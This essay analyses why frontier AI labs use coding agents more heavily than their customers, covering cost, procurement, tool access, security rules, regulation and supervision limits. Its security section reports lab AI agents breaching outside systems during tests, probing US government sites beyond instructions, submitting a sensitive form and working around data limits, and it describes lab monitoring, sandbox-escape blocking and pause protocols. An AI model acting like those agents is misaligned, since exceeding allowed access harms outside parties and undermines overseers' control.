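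The increase was recent. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median stays near zero through February, reaches about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, then climbs steeply from late July. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, estimates the recent growth rate using breakpoint fits, which allow the rate to change at some date.

Such growth can't last long, because six more monthly doublings would take $600 a day to $38,400. The dollar figures can also rise when a researcher switches to a model with a higher listed price, even if the number of tokens stays the same.

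Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that the 90th percentile is more than ten times the median. He suggests that a few researchers are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so some of the spread must come from differences between jobs. Either way, free use lets people use the models very heavily, but not everyone does.

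A few heavy users can still account for most of the bill. If a tenth of researchers each use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% each use at least $600, the average researcher uses at least $940, even if the remaining half use nothing. A firm whose 100 engineers matched that average would owe at least $21.6 million a year at listed prices, assuming 230 working days.

Whether such a bill makes sense depends partly on what the staff cost. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measures research inputs partly by agent usage relative to human labour costs. The table illustrates this comparison by assuming that a lab researcher costs $1 million a year and an engineer at an ordinary firm costs $200,000. These are not OpenAI's figures.

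| | Lab researcher | Ordinary engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per working day | about $4,350 | about $870 |
| $600 of AI use, relative to labour cost | 14% | 69% |
| $7,000 of AI use, relative to labour cost | 161% | 805% |
| Time that $600 of AI must save to pay for itself | 1.1 hours | 5.5 hours |

At the same price, the lab needs to save only about an hour of the researcher's eight-hour day, while the ordinary firm needs to save most of the engineer's. A lab can justify far heavier use than a typical firm even if both managers are equally careful with money. The calculation assumes the person's time is worth what the employer pays for it. Even by this measure, some of the lab's usage may not be worth its price, because a researcher who isn't charged has little reason to avoid a $50 agent run that saves two minutes.

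### Why the lab pays less than the listed price

The Rundown AI argues that large inference budgets let labs adopt new ways of working at scale, but notes that the published figures do not show what OpenAI pays to run the agents. The listed price must also contribute to training, sales, customer support and any profit. When an employee uses the model, the lab mainly pays for chips and electricity. If those came to 40% of the listed price, the median researcher's $600 of usage at that price would cost OpenAI $240.

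That is the full cost only if the chips have nothing more valuable to do. If an agent runs overnight on chips that would otherwise stand idle, the extra cost is little more than the electricity. If it runs at midday, when the lab is turning customers away, the lab also loses the revenue those customers would have brought in, and the real cost may approach the full $600. The same chips could also have run an experiment or helped train the next model.

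An episode at OpenAI in August shows how quickly a lab can put chips to another use. On 7 August, the company restricted where researchers could run Astra because of concern about the model's cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. They cover training, not staff use of coding agents, but they suggest that when a lab uses chips internally for one purpose, it gives up another use for them.

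Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is also growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's decision not to limit its staff's use of AI is therefore a choice about how to allocate its chips, whereas Google has chosen to limit staff use.

### Approval and spending at ordinary firms

In the Levelpath survey, 72% of AI purchases above $10,000 took at least 11 weeks to approve. Adoption among OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters rose from 20% to 75% in less than half that time. A firm that started such a purchase when they were at 20% would probably still have been waiting for approval when they reached 75%.

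But those 11 weeks come before a firm becomes a customer, so they don't explain why existing customers trail OpenAI by 6 to 11 months. For a firm that has yet to sign a contract, they would extend that lag to roughly 8 to 14 months. Avoiding procurement therefore puts a lab a few months further ahead, mostly of firms that haven't bought anything yet.

Some checks continue after the purchase. An insurer that has approved a coding agent may need another security review before the agent can read claims that contain medical details. Data rules can also block public models, as they do at some larger German companies. A lab's staff can often send sensitive code to their own company's model without handing it to an outside vendor, though the lab still has to control what the agent does with it. Staff lose this advantage when they want a rival's product. Most Google employees, for example, needed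 an exception to use Claude Code.

In its study of enterprise customers, OpenAI treats access as only part of the problem and advises firms to connect agents to their data, set clear permissions, arrange human review and help employees share methods that work. It also reports that American public companies that had adopted its enterprise product had more assets, more workers and higher research spending than those that had not. Large firms can have slow purchasing departments, so if procurement were the main obstacle, we might expect them not to be customers. They evidently get through it, perhaps because they can afford lawyers and security staff to do the reviews. The study can't show whether money causes adoption, and OpenAI has an interest in customers blaming their own organisation rather than the product.

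Once a firm has approved an agent, it has to control the bill. Willison mentions stories of companies surprised by the cost of their staff's use of AI models. Flat monthly subscriptions make the cost predictable, but a vendor loses money if subscribers run agents all day. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how two labs handled OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents. Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using it because it judged the computing demands unsustainable at a flat rate. OpenAI let people run it through a $23-a-month subscription. The $1.3 million bill belonged to Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who had already joined OpenAI. It works out at about $43,000 a day, far more than any subscription could cover.

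Spending limits are a poor explanation for why customers were behind in the first half of 2026. Trying Codex costs very little, and most people at customer organisations hadn't tried it. The large customer in Amodei's example had 3,000 developers and a budget of $50 million. If that budget covers a year, it allows about $72 per developer per working day, more than the roughly $50 that OpenAI's median researcher was using in April. By August, $72 would have paid for about an eighth of the median researcher's daily usage. A customer that now wants its staff to work as OpenAI's researchers do would need a much larger budget, even if its staff were equally skilled and had the same tools.

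## Are labs fast because they build models, or because they are software companies?

Engineers at frontier labs probably use coding agents so widely mostly because the labs are software companies. By the summer of 2026, nine in ten professional developers worldwide used an agent at work every week, and very few of them worked at a frontier lab. Some Google engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding that spring, even though Google builds frontier models. It is less clear why some labs hand so much of their work to agents, or why OpenAI's lawyers use agents so heavily. Building models may contribute to both.

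Besides building models, a lab differs from an insurer in having mostly technical staff, newer code, and people who are enthusiastic about AI. A fair test therefore needs to include software companies that don't build frontier models. Suppose 90% of a lab's engineers use agents every day and 30% of an insurer's do. If the figure at a software company that only buys models is 80%, then 50 points of the 60-point gap are associated with being a software company and 10 with building models. If it is 40%, those numbers are reversed. Looking for labs that adopt slowly would also help show whether building models is enough to make a company fast.

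### Developers outside the labs

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). The weekly figure is not far below the 98% of OpenAI's staff who used Codex over 28 days, although survey answers are less reliable than logs.

Only 16% of the developers JetBrains surveyed used Codex at work. For every Codex user, between four and five others used only rival agents. Across whole organisations, closing the gap in breadth of adoption between OpenAI and its customers would take almost five people who use only rival agents for each Codex user. If developers at those customers resemble the ones surveyed, most of the gap among developers exists only because OpenAI's records leave out other companies' agents. The survey didn't include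 accountants or lawyers, so it can't show whether the same is true of them.

A lab's staff have the advantage of hearing about its products immediately. About half of Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Code within five days of getting it. By contrast, JetBrains (2026) reported in April that only 27% of developers worldwide had heard of Codex in January 2026. Just 3% used it at work, while 28% used the ChatGPT chatbot for coding. By the summer, 65% had heard of Codex, and among those who had, the share using it rose from about 11% to 25%. Awareness grew 2.4-fold and use among developers who knew of Codex grew 2.2-fold, so roughly half the growth in use came from more developers learning that it existed.

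Depth is harder to compare. The same survey asked what percentage of last month's work code was written entirely by agents, by developers with some AI help, and by developers alone. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of 47%, 38% and 27%. These add up to 112% because people chose from broad bands, such as 21% to 40%. Scaled to total 100%, they become about 42%, 34% and 24%. The table compares them with company figures from earlier in 2026.

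| Whose code | AI share | What counts as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Developers worldwide, narrow count | about 42% | code that agents wrote entirely |
| Developers worldwide, broad count | about 76% | the same, plus code written with some AI help |
| Spotify | 73% | proposed code changes that AI writes |
| Google | 75% | code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Anthropic | over 80% | merged lines the company can attribute to Claude |

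Anthropic's share is higher than even the broad count for developers worldwide, so its engineers are almost certainly ahead of the typical developer. Google may be well ahead or only level, depending on how much lightly assisted code its 75% includes. Spotify builds no frontier model, yet its figure is close to both labs', which favours the "software company" explanation. However, a vendor publicised Spotify as a success story, so it may not be typical.

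The worldwide average also includes a large group who already work much as Anthropic's engineers do. JetBrains classes about 31% of developers as "agentic coders", and agents write 84% of their code on average. The published results cover regions, programming languages, seniority and tools but not types of employer, so they don't show whether these developers are concentrated at software companies. How much of their code developers have agents write can also vary greatly for reasons other than building models. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers have agents write more than 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe, though few developers in any of these places build frontier models.

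### Meta as a customer

Meta trains its own models, so it isn't an ordinary firm, but it bought Claude Code from Anthropic as any other customer would. About 60,000 Meta employees used the tool early in 2026, according to figures from The Information that 鲍 relays in *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*. That was about 77% of the roughly 78,000 employees Meta had before layoffs in the spring. This share is much closer to OpenAI's 98% than to the 17.3% at OpenAI's customers, which suggests that a large software company can adopt an agent widely without having built it.

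By October the number had halved to about 30,000. The layoffs covered about a tenth of the staff, so they could explain at most a quarter of the fall. Over the same period Meta introduced MetaCode, an in-house coding assistant that now has more than 30,000 users, so many employees had probably switched tools rather than stopped using agents.

Meta's spending suggests that its lag is mainly in depth. In early autumn, it paid Anthropic more than $105 million for Claude Code over 28 days, or about $3,500 per user. That is $175 a day over 20 working days, close to the $150 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using in June. By mid-August, the OpenAI figure had risen to more than $600. The comparison is rough, because a few heavy users can raise Meta's average and its users include people who do no research.

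### The dispute over Google's engineers

On 13 April 2026 Yegge, who had worked at Google for about 13 years, relayed a friend's claim that its engineers had adopted AI no further than those at the tractor maker John Deere. He thought most of the industry followed the same pattern, with 20% of engineers using agents heavily, 20% refusing AI and 60% relying on chat tools or simpler assistants. He also blamed a long hiring freeze for keeping out newcomers who could have told Google that it was behind, as Willison records. VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back* reports that the friend also said some staff could not use Claude Code because it was "the enemy", and that Gemini wasn't yet good enough for the most advanced work with agents.

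Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the claim "absolute nonsense". Osmani replied that more than 40,000 engineers were using agents every week, and a DeepMind engineering lead said teams had agents running around the clock.

Osmani didn't say how many software engineers Google has. If it had about 44,000, its 40,000 users would match the 90% weekly use that JetBrains found among developers soon afterwards. If it had 80,000, only half would be using agents each week, a lower rate than JetBrains found.

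Osmani was describing the breadth of adoption, while Yegge cared about its depth. Yegge offered to retract the criticism if Google could show that its engineers used enough tokens and had replaced their old ways of working. Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer, correctly objected that token use doesn't measure productivity, but it would still have helped to show how much of people's work involved agents.

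Neither side offered strong evidence. Yegge relied on one friend and later on anonymous employees who wrote in to agree, and people who think their company is doing well have less reason to contact a critic. Google's defenders included executives at a company that sells coding tools. JetBrains' survey somewhat supports Yegge's description of the industry. In it, 31% of developers mostly use agents, 47% write code with AI's help and 23% write most of their code by hand. But agents still write about a tenth of the last group's code, so those developers are hardly refusing to use them, and the survey has no separate results for Google.

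Bloomberg's reporting, which ran in The Star, draws on several current and former employees, so it is better evidence that Google had a problem. They described engineers struggling to adopt AI coding at all, even though one former employee said AI use counted in performance reviews. This supports the view that a frontier lab can lag in how deeply it uses AI, but not that Google as a whole was like John Deere.

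Yegge also claimed that DeepMind used AI much more than the rest of Google, according to Business Insider's *The drama between a software engineering veteran and Google is heating up*. DeepMind builds the models and most of Google doesn't, but their access to tools also differed. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* reports that some DeepMind staff could use Claude for coding while most other employees had only Gemini. If DeepMind was ahead, its staff's experience with models and some staff's access to Claude are both plausible reasons.

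### When a lab cannot use its rivals' tools

A lab often can't buy whichever coding agent its engineers like best, as an insurer can, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products or train competing models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude in August 2025 and said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. Some of the later rise in Codex use inside OpenAI may therefore have come from engineers switching from Claude Code, and OpenAI's records would not have shown the switch.

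Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, used Claude through Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, until Anthropic blocked them in January 2026. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told colleagues to expect "a hit on productivity" but thought the ban would push them to build their own coding products. A company can evidently train large models and still depend on another company's models for everyday programming.

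In one respect, building models makes adoption slower. Meta's applied AI engineers could use Claude Code and Codex, but internal guidelines limited how they did so, and Meta told teams in one memo to pause some tasks in case the tools' output ended up in its training data, as Mann reports in The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex*. A bank that isn't training a competing model doesn't have this concern.

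Companies also restrict rival tools voluntarily. Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on its staff's use of Claude, but cut that budget by more than a third to save money and promote its own tools. Its programmers preferred Claude Code to Microsoft's Copilot, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is getting worse as Google and Anthropic nerf AI models*. Amazon did not let its engineers use Claude Code and Codex until around May 2026, according to Orosz (2026) in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*.

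Google relaxed its own rule in September. All its engineers can now use Claude models through Antigravity, according to 商傳媒's *Google 開放工程師使用 Claude AI 模型整合趨勢挑戰內部自研* (2026), which says some had been unhappy with Gemini's limits as a coding model. Gemini remains the default, and Google sets quotas on Claude (Abdullahi, *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*, 2026). If Google's engineers start using agents much more, that would suggest their limited choice of tools had been holding them back, although better versions of Gemini could also explain the increase.

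Anthropic and OpenAI rarely face this conflict, because many outside developers would choose their agents anyway. In JetBrains' survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work and 6% used Antigravity. Building a model speeds up adoption most when the company's own agent is among the best available.

### Company size and old code

Size could also explain why Google looks slower than Anthropic or OpenAI. *Laggards* (2026), an essay by a former Google employee who spent five years working on change there, describes changing the company as far harder than its author expected after Facebook's move to mobile. In Amodei's experience, start-ups also adopt AI faster than large enterprises. But Meta got Claude Code to about three-quarters of its 78,000 employees, so size alone doesn't prevent wide use.

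The evidence on old code is weaker. Developers who mainly use C or C++, which are often used in long-lived systems, write 38% of their code entirely by hand, compared with 27% for developers overall. Those who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript have agents write 54% to 55% of their code. Python, the usual language of AI research, is in the middle with Java, where agents write 48% to 51%, so a lab's choice of language can't explain much of its lead. Having little old code might still help, but language is a poor guide to a program's age, and C and C++ are also common where mistakes are especially harmful.

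### Staff who don't write software

The best evidence that building models matters comes from lawyers. OpenAI's lawyers get most of their AI output from Codex, while legal users at other organisations get very little of theirs from it. OpenAI's high proportion of programmers can't directly explain this difference, because the comparison covers only legal staff. It could contribute indirectly if engineers connect an agent to the lawyers' files or show the lawyers how to use it.

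Lawyers at a company like Spotify would make a better comparison, because they also work among programmers but their employer doesn't sell the agent. If their use were close to that of OpenAI's lawyers, the likelier explanation would be that OpenAI is a software company. If it were closer to that of lawyers elsewhere, the cause would more likely be specific to the lab, such as its staff's familiarity with models or its push to get everyone using its own product.

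## How do security rules slow AI use inside labs?

Security rules have delayed some research projects at frontier labs, but they haven't stopped staff from using more AI overall. In July and August 2026, OpenAI restricted how its researchers could train its newest models, and some of that work stopped for weeks. Yet the median researcher's use of coding agents roughly quadrupled between June and mid-August. In September, OpenAI also stopped internal use of its frontier models, probably for about six days.

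### What a lab has to protect

Unlike an insurer, a lab that runs its own model doesn't have to send its code to an outside vendor, but it has more to lose if its secrets leak. These include research code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying the lab or keeping its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI tightened its controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more closely, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). It reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model that January.

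By 2026 labs also had to guard against their own agents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the incidents that led to the newer rules. OpenAI models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

Fast adoption added to the need for security rules. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, partly because staff were running autonomous agents at a scale that its usual access controls and monitoring could not handle. A firm that runs only a few agents, such as an insurer, doesn't have this problem yet.

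### What the rules cost a researcher

Labs restrict what staff can read, what their computers can connect to, where they can run a model and which versions they can use. Some labs also record what staff and agents do.

OpenAI now lets fewer employees see sensitive projects or enter the spaces where colleagues may discuss them, a practice it calls "information tenting", according to Futurism. A researcher without access to a project might spend a day on a fault that someone on the project has already fixed. If her agent has only her permissions, it can't find the fix either. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, credit part of their company's success to chat channels that all colleagues can read, a benefit that tenting gives up for the most secret projects.

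Network rules can delay agents more than people. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI keeps some proprietary technology on offline computers and requires explicit approval for every external connection. Anthropic's computing clusters also block outgoing traffic by default. Suppose a researcher leaves an agent working overnight, and at 1 a.m. it needs a software package it isn't allowed to download. If nobody approves the connection until 9 a.m., the lab loses eight hours of the agent's work but only the few minutes the researcher spends asking for approval. A lab can avoid many such delays by keeping approved copies of common packages on its own network.

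A lab may require work on its riskiest models to take place in a separate high-security environment, a set of computers with stronger isolation than the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a requirement for all work involving Astra. Before a researcher can resume an experiment, her team must move its code and data into the new environment and check that everything still runs. OpenAI also removed some shared services that an attacker might exploit. This makes the research systems safer, but an agent may lose some of the connections to files and internal tools that made it useful.

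Time limits mostly apply to unusual versions of a model. A "helpful-only" model complies with any request, including ones the public version would refuse, and researchers use it for work such as safety testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, covered five companies in a November 2025 survey. At least two of them gave staff access to these models only for a limited time, after they applied and showed a legitimate research need. Researchers may have to reapply when their access runs out. Most staff are unaffected, because they can fix bugs or draft contracts with the ordinary version.

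One company in the survey logged everything staff sent to its models and everything the models returned, and kept the records for at least 30 days. Logging alone reduces researchers' privacy but otherwise affects them little. Live monitoring takes more computing because it uses other AI systems to examine what a model does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. At that rate, a fixed number of chips would do about a sixth less work, because 20 of every 120 units of computing would go to monitoring. The overhead varies widely between kinds of training and testing, and OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's coding agents, so the new rules may have added much less than this to everyday use.

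Monitoring can also interrupt work. When OpenAI's system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity. A researcher could therefore lose part of a day to a false alarm.

OpenAI's 2025 rules do not seem to have prevented wide adoption of AI inside the company. Reports of tenting and the network limits appeared in July 2025. About 40% of the company's staff were using Codex a month later, and almost all of them were by June 2026. Adoption might have been faster without the rules. The evidence about the rules is thin because SiliconANGLE, Futurism and Dataconomy all relay the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI.

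Some security measures probably speed up adoption. A cautious engineer will want to approve each command from an agent that can reach her company's live systems, but she can leave an agent alone for hours in a sealed environment, where its mistakes do less damage. Anthropic uses isolation or automatic checks for its staff's most autonomous agents, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before anyone merges them. OpenAI runs persistent agents, which work for long periods, using a combination of isolation, automatic review, separate agent identities and activity logs. Without such measures, a careful lab would have to forbid that kind of use or supervise it much more closely.

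### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

In the November 2025 survey, OpenAI said that a model with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development, even if the company never released it. OpenAI had no such model then, but by August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks might make it one. The Hugging Face breach had already led OpenAI to restrict training in July.

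Most of the restrictions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A model learning to program has to run its code, so OpenAI gives it containers, which are isolated spaces for running software.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | shut the container service, then restored it with tighter limits | training that needs containers |
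| after 20 July | paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | allowed Astra only in higher-security environments | training and experiments with Astra |
| 18 August | still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | its most advanced training |

The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing used for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their experiments to work under the new limits. The total hardly changed after the August restriction, because a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models.

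OpenAI published these changes as percentages, but together they reveal how large Astra's share was. If Astra-class models had A units out of every 100 before the restriction, then:

0.85 × 0.592 × A = 0.172 × (100 − A)

The left side is the part of Astra's loss that other models made up for, and the right side is their gain. Solving the equation gives an A of about 25.5.

| Computing for reinforcement learning | Before 7 August | A week later |
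|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra had only about a quarter of the computing to begin with, so other work could use what it lost. Less could be redirected this way after the July restriction, because the container service supported training on many models at once. A rule that covers a single model mostly moves computing to other work, so it causes less delay than closing a service the whole lab depends on.

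A project can still be delayed when its computing is redirected to other work. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes Astra more reliable. When she loses access to Astra, a colleague uses the chips to test a different idea on an older model. The lab still learns something, but her question goes unanswered until her experiment moves to the new environment. If she tests her method on the older model instead, she may get a useful answer sooner, but she will have to check later that it holds for Astra. OpenAI describes the new security standards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of experiments were still waiting to move.

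There are other reasons to be careful with the 59.2%. It measures a further fall after the disruption in July. Between 20 July and 6 August, Astra-class experiments used most of their computing to test the new safeguards, so the August fall partly reflects less safety testing and is a poor measure of how much ordinary research OpenAI lost. The figures also cover a single week, and the allocation to other models might have risen anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching models, and that some of them reported finding other uses for the computing.

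These figures don't cover the median researcher's use of coding agents, which was rising steeply just as the restrictions began. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's total computing power had grown too, and some of the extra agent use may have gone into rebuilding experiments for the new environments. Even so, the median would probably not have risen so fast if the restrictions had seriously limited everyday use of agents.

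The 7 August rules did affect some everyday work, because OpenAI began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, even outside training and testing. A researcher who wanted Astra as a coding assistant faced stricter conditions than one who used an older model. For many ordinary jobs, such as fixing a script, the researcher could switch to an older model with little loss.

### When a lab restricts staff use directly

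OpenAI halted training again in September after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. This time, it also halted use of its frontier models within the company. OpenAI resumed both internal use and reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If internal use stopped when the company announced the halt, staff went without those models for about six days.

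Such a halt reduces a lab's lead over its customers more than a pause in training does. If staff get a model six weeks before customers but can't use it for six of those days, they lose a seventh of their head start. A pause in training may delay the model for staff and customers alike, which leaves the gap between them about the same. In either case, staff who can still use an older model lose only the newer model's advantage over it, which may be small for routine work.

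A six-day pause is much shorter than the 11 weeks or more that many firms need to approve an AI purchase, but a lab may face such pauses repeatedly. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. These pauses are harder to plan around than a slow purchase because they follow unexpected incidents, so researchers can't schedule experiments around them. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep restrictions short. Nolan points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to appear attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lose customers to a competitor.

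Anthropic chose a narrower restriction in October, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations in response to unintended actions by Claude (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on access to data, with minimal effect on the outside world.

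Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. A researcher measuring how well Claude finds information online can no longer send it to real websites. She might use saved copies of pages instead, but these take time to prepare and don't change as real sites do. The suspension applies only to evaluations, although some of the incidents happened while staff were using Claude for their own work. An engineer can still ask Claude to look something up while fixing a bug, unless another rule prevents it. The suspension could delay staff indirectly if Anthropic needs longer to test a new model before letting them use it.

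Over the summer, Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some parts were still waiting for human review. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

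### The staff time that security takes

Security can slow a lab even when nobody loses access, because staff have to spend time on the security work. Anthropic's April effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

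If those engineers spent an average of ten weeks each, the effort took 1,500 engineer-weeks, or nearly 29 years of one person's work. The ten weeks is a guess based on Anthropic's dates, and some of this work would have been necessary anyway. The effort probably took some time away from the tools that Anthropic's staff use, because product engineers build them. But the company launched Claude Tag in June, and Claude's share of its production code was above 80% in May, so the effort evidently didn't stop Anthropic from using its own agents heavily.

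Agents may reduce the burden of security work. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It already uses them to run simulated attacks on its research environments. If this succeeds, faster adoption will reduce some of the burden it created, but the lab will also depend more on agents it has to monitor.

### Do laws on internal use add delay?

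Laws probably add much less delay than the labs' own rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared how several laws treated models that a company uses only internally. The table shows the position it described in January 2026 for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which sets out how signatories can comply with the Act.

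| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use? | yes, explicitly | yes, explicitly, within the state | apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Main routine duty | summaries of internal use every quarter | summaries of internal use every quarter | a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially |
| Reporting of serious incidents | within 15 days | within 72 hours | required throughout the model's life |

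None of these duties requires a lab to get a regulator's permission before staff start using a model. California and New York also require a yearly review of a lab's safety framework, but staff can keep working while colleagues do the review. Incident reports take time too, though a lab would have to investigate a serious incident anyway.

Writing a risk report before giving staff access to a model might delay its use inside a lab. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a lab write a report, including an argument that the use is safe, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They propose a format that would satisfy all three sets of rules, so that a lab wouldn't have to write three reports. If the report took a week and nobody could use the model until it was finished, a six-week head start would shrink to five weeks. A lab that prepared most of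 the report while training the model could lose less than a week.

The EU rules are the hardest to apply to everyday use. The AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A model that only helps to design experiments might qualify, but a coding agent that lawyers and recruiters also use probably would not. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow but note that some of its boundaries are untested. A cautious lab might ask its lawyers before giving a new model to more departments, and that review could take longer than the reporting.

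Kwon and Casper worry about too little oversight rather than too much delay. The California and New York laws depend on whether a lab uses a model "extensively", but neither defines the word or provides for independent checks of what a lab reports. In the EU, the company itself decides which changes to a model are material enough to require a new assessment. Quarterly summaries also come less often than new models. If a lab upgraded its model every 57 days, staff could start using one the day after a summary and move to its successor about a month before the next summary was due.

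## How do team habits and limited attention slow uptake?

Even with free, unlimited coding agents, a researcher has only so many hours a day to instruct them, correct them and check their work. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they were using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. Habit probably slowed labs' uptake most in 2025. Now that many researchers run several agents at once, the time needed to supervise them probably limits uptake more.

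### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The study combined 132 survey responses, 53 interviews and an automated analysis of 200,000 Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier.

An employee with average use who could fully delegate 20% of her work to Claude would still be supervising it on another 39%, or about two-thirds of the work she did with Claude. These figures come from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* and are rough because it offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, with some taking it to mean no checking and others only light checking.

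Respondents were asked for their names at the start of the questionnaire, and about half had answered a general post on the company's chat system, which may have attracted enthusiasts. Both factors would tend to make Claude look more useful, so they can't explain why staff thought they could hand over so little work to it.

The interviews suggest several reasons for slow uptake. Staff gave Claude work that was much quicker to check than to do, and kept high-stakes work and design work that depended on knowing the company. Explaining a task also took effort. One engineer called this a "cold start problem" because he knew a lot about his team's code that Claude didn't, and he sometimes found it quicker to do a task himself than to write all of that down. Another rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they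 used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

Other engineers worried about losing their skills. An engineer who looks for a fault by hand reads a lot of code unrelated to it and learns how the system works along the way. If Claude finds the fault for her, she misses that learning and may be worse at spotting a bad fix next time. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires the skills that people may lose by using it. Some engineers therefore solve an occasional problem without AI to stay in practice. Their colleagues were less concerned, and one said he could relearn the skills if he ever needed them.

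Mentoring changed too. One employee sent 80% to 90% of his questions to Claude instead of colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to her less often, although she thought they now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together. Less mentoring doesn't slow adoption immediately, and may even be a sign of it, but it could matter later if junior engineers have to supervise agents without the judgement their seniors used to pass on.

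These answers are a baseline for 2025, when Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a newer Anthropic measure, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision, so this isn't full delegation. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but it suggests that staff now hand over much larger pieces of work than they did in 2025.

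### How attention limits the number of agents

Each task that a person gives to an agent takes some of her time, however long the agent then works alone. She has to describe the job, answer questions or correct mistakes, and review the result. That sets a ceiling on how much she can delegate:

tasks per day = minutes available for supervision ÷ minutes of attention per task

agents running on average = tasks per day × hours each task runs ÷ hours in the working day

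Suppose an engineer has five hours a day left after meetings to supervise AI agents. Each task takes 30 minutes of her time (5 to explain, 10 to correct and 15 to review), so she can manage ten a day. If an agent takes two hours per task, her agents run for a total of 20 hours, which averages 2.5 agents running at once over an eight-hour day. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which changes one of them at a time.

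| Change | Her attention per task | Tasks per day | Agents running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 10 | 2.5 |
| Agents work twice as fast | 30 minutes | 10 | 1.25 |
| Each task is twice as big and takes four hours | 30 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| Another AI does the review | 15 minutes | 20 | 5 |

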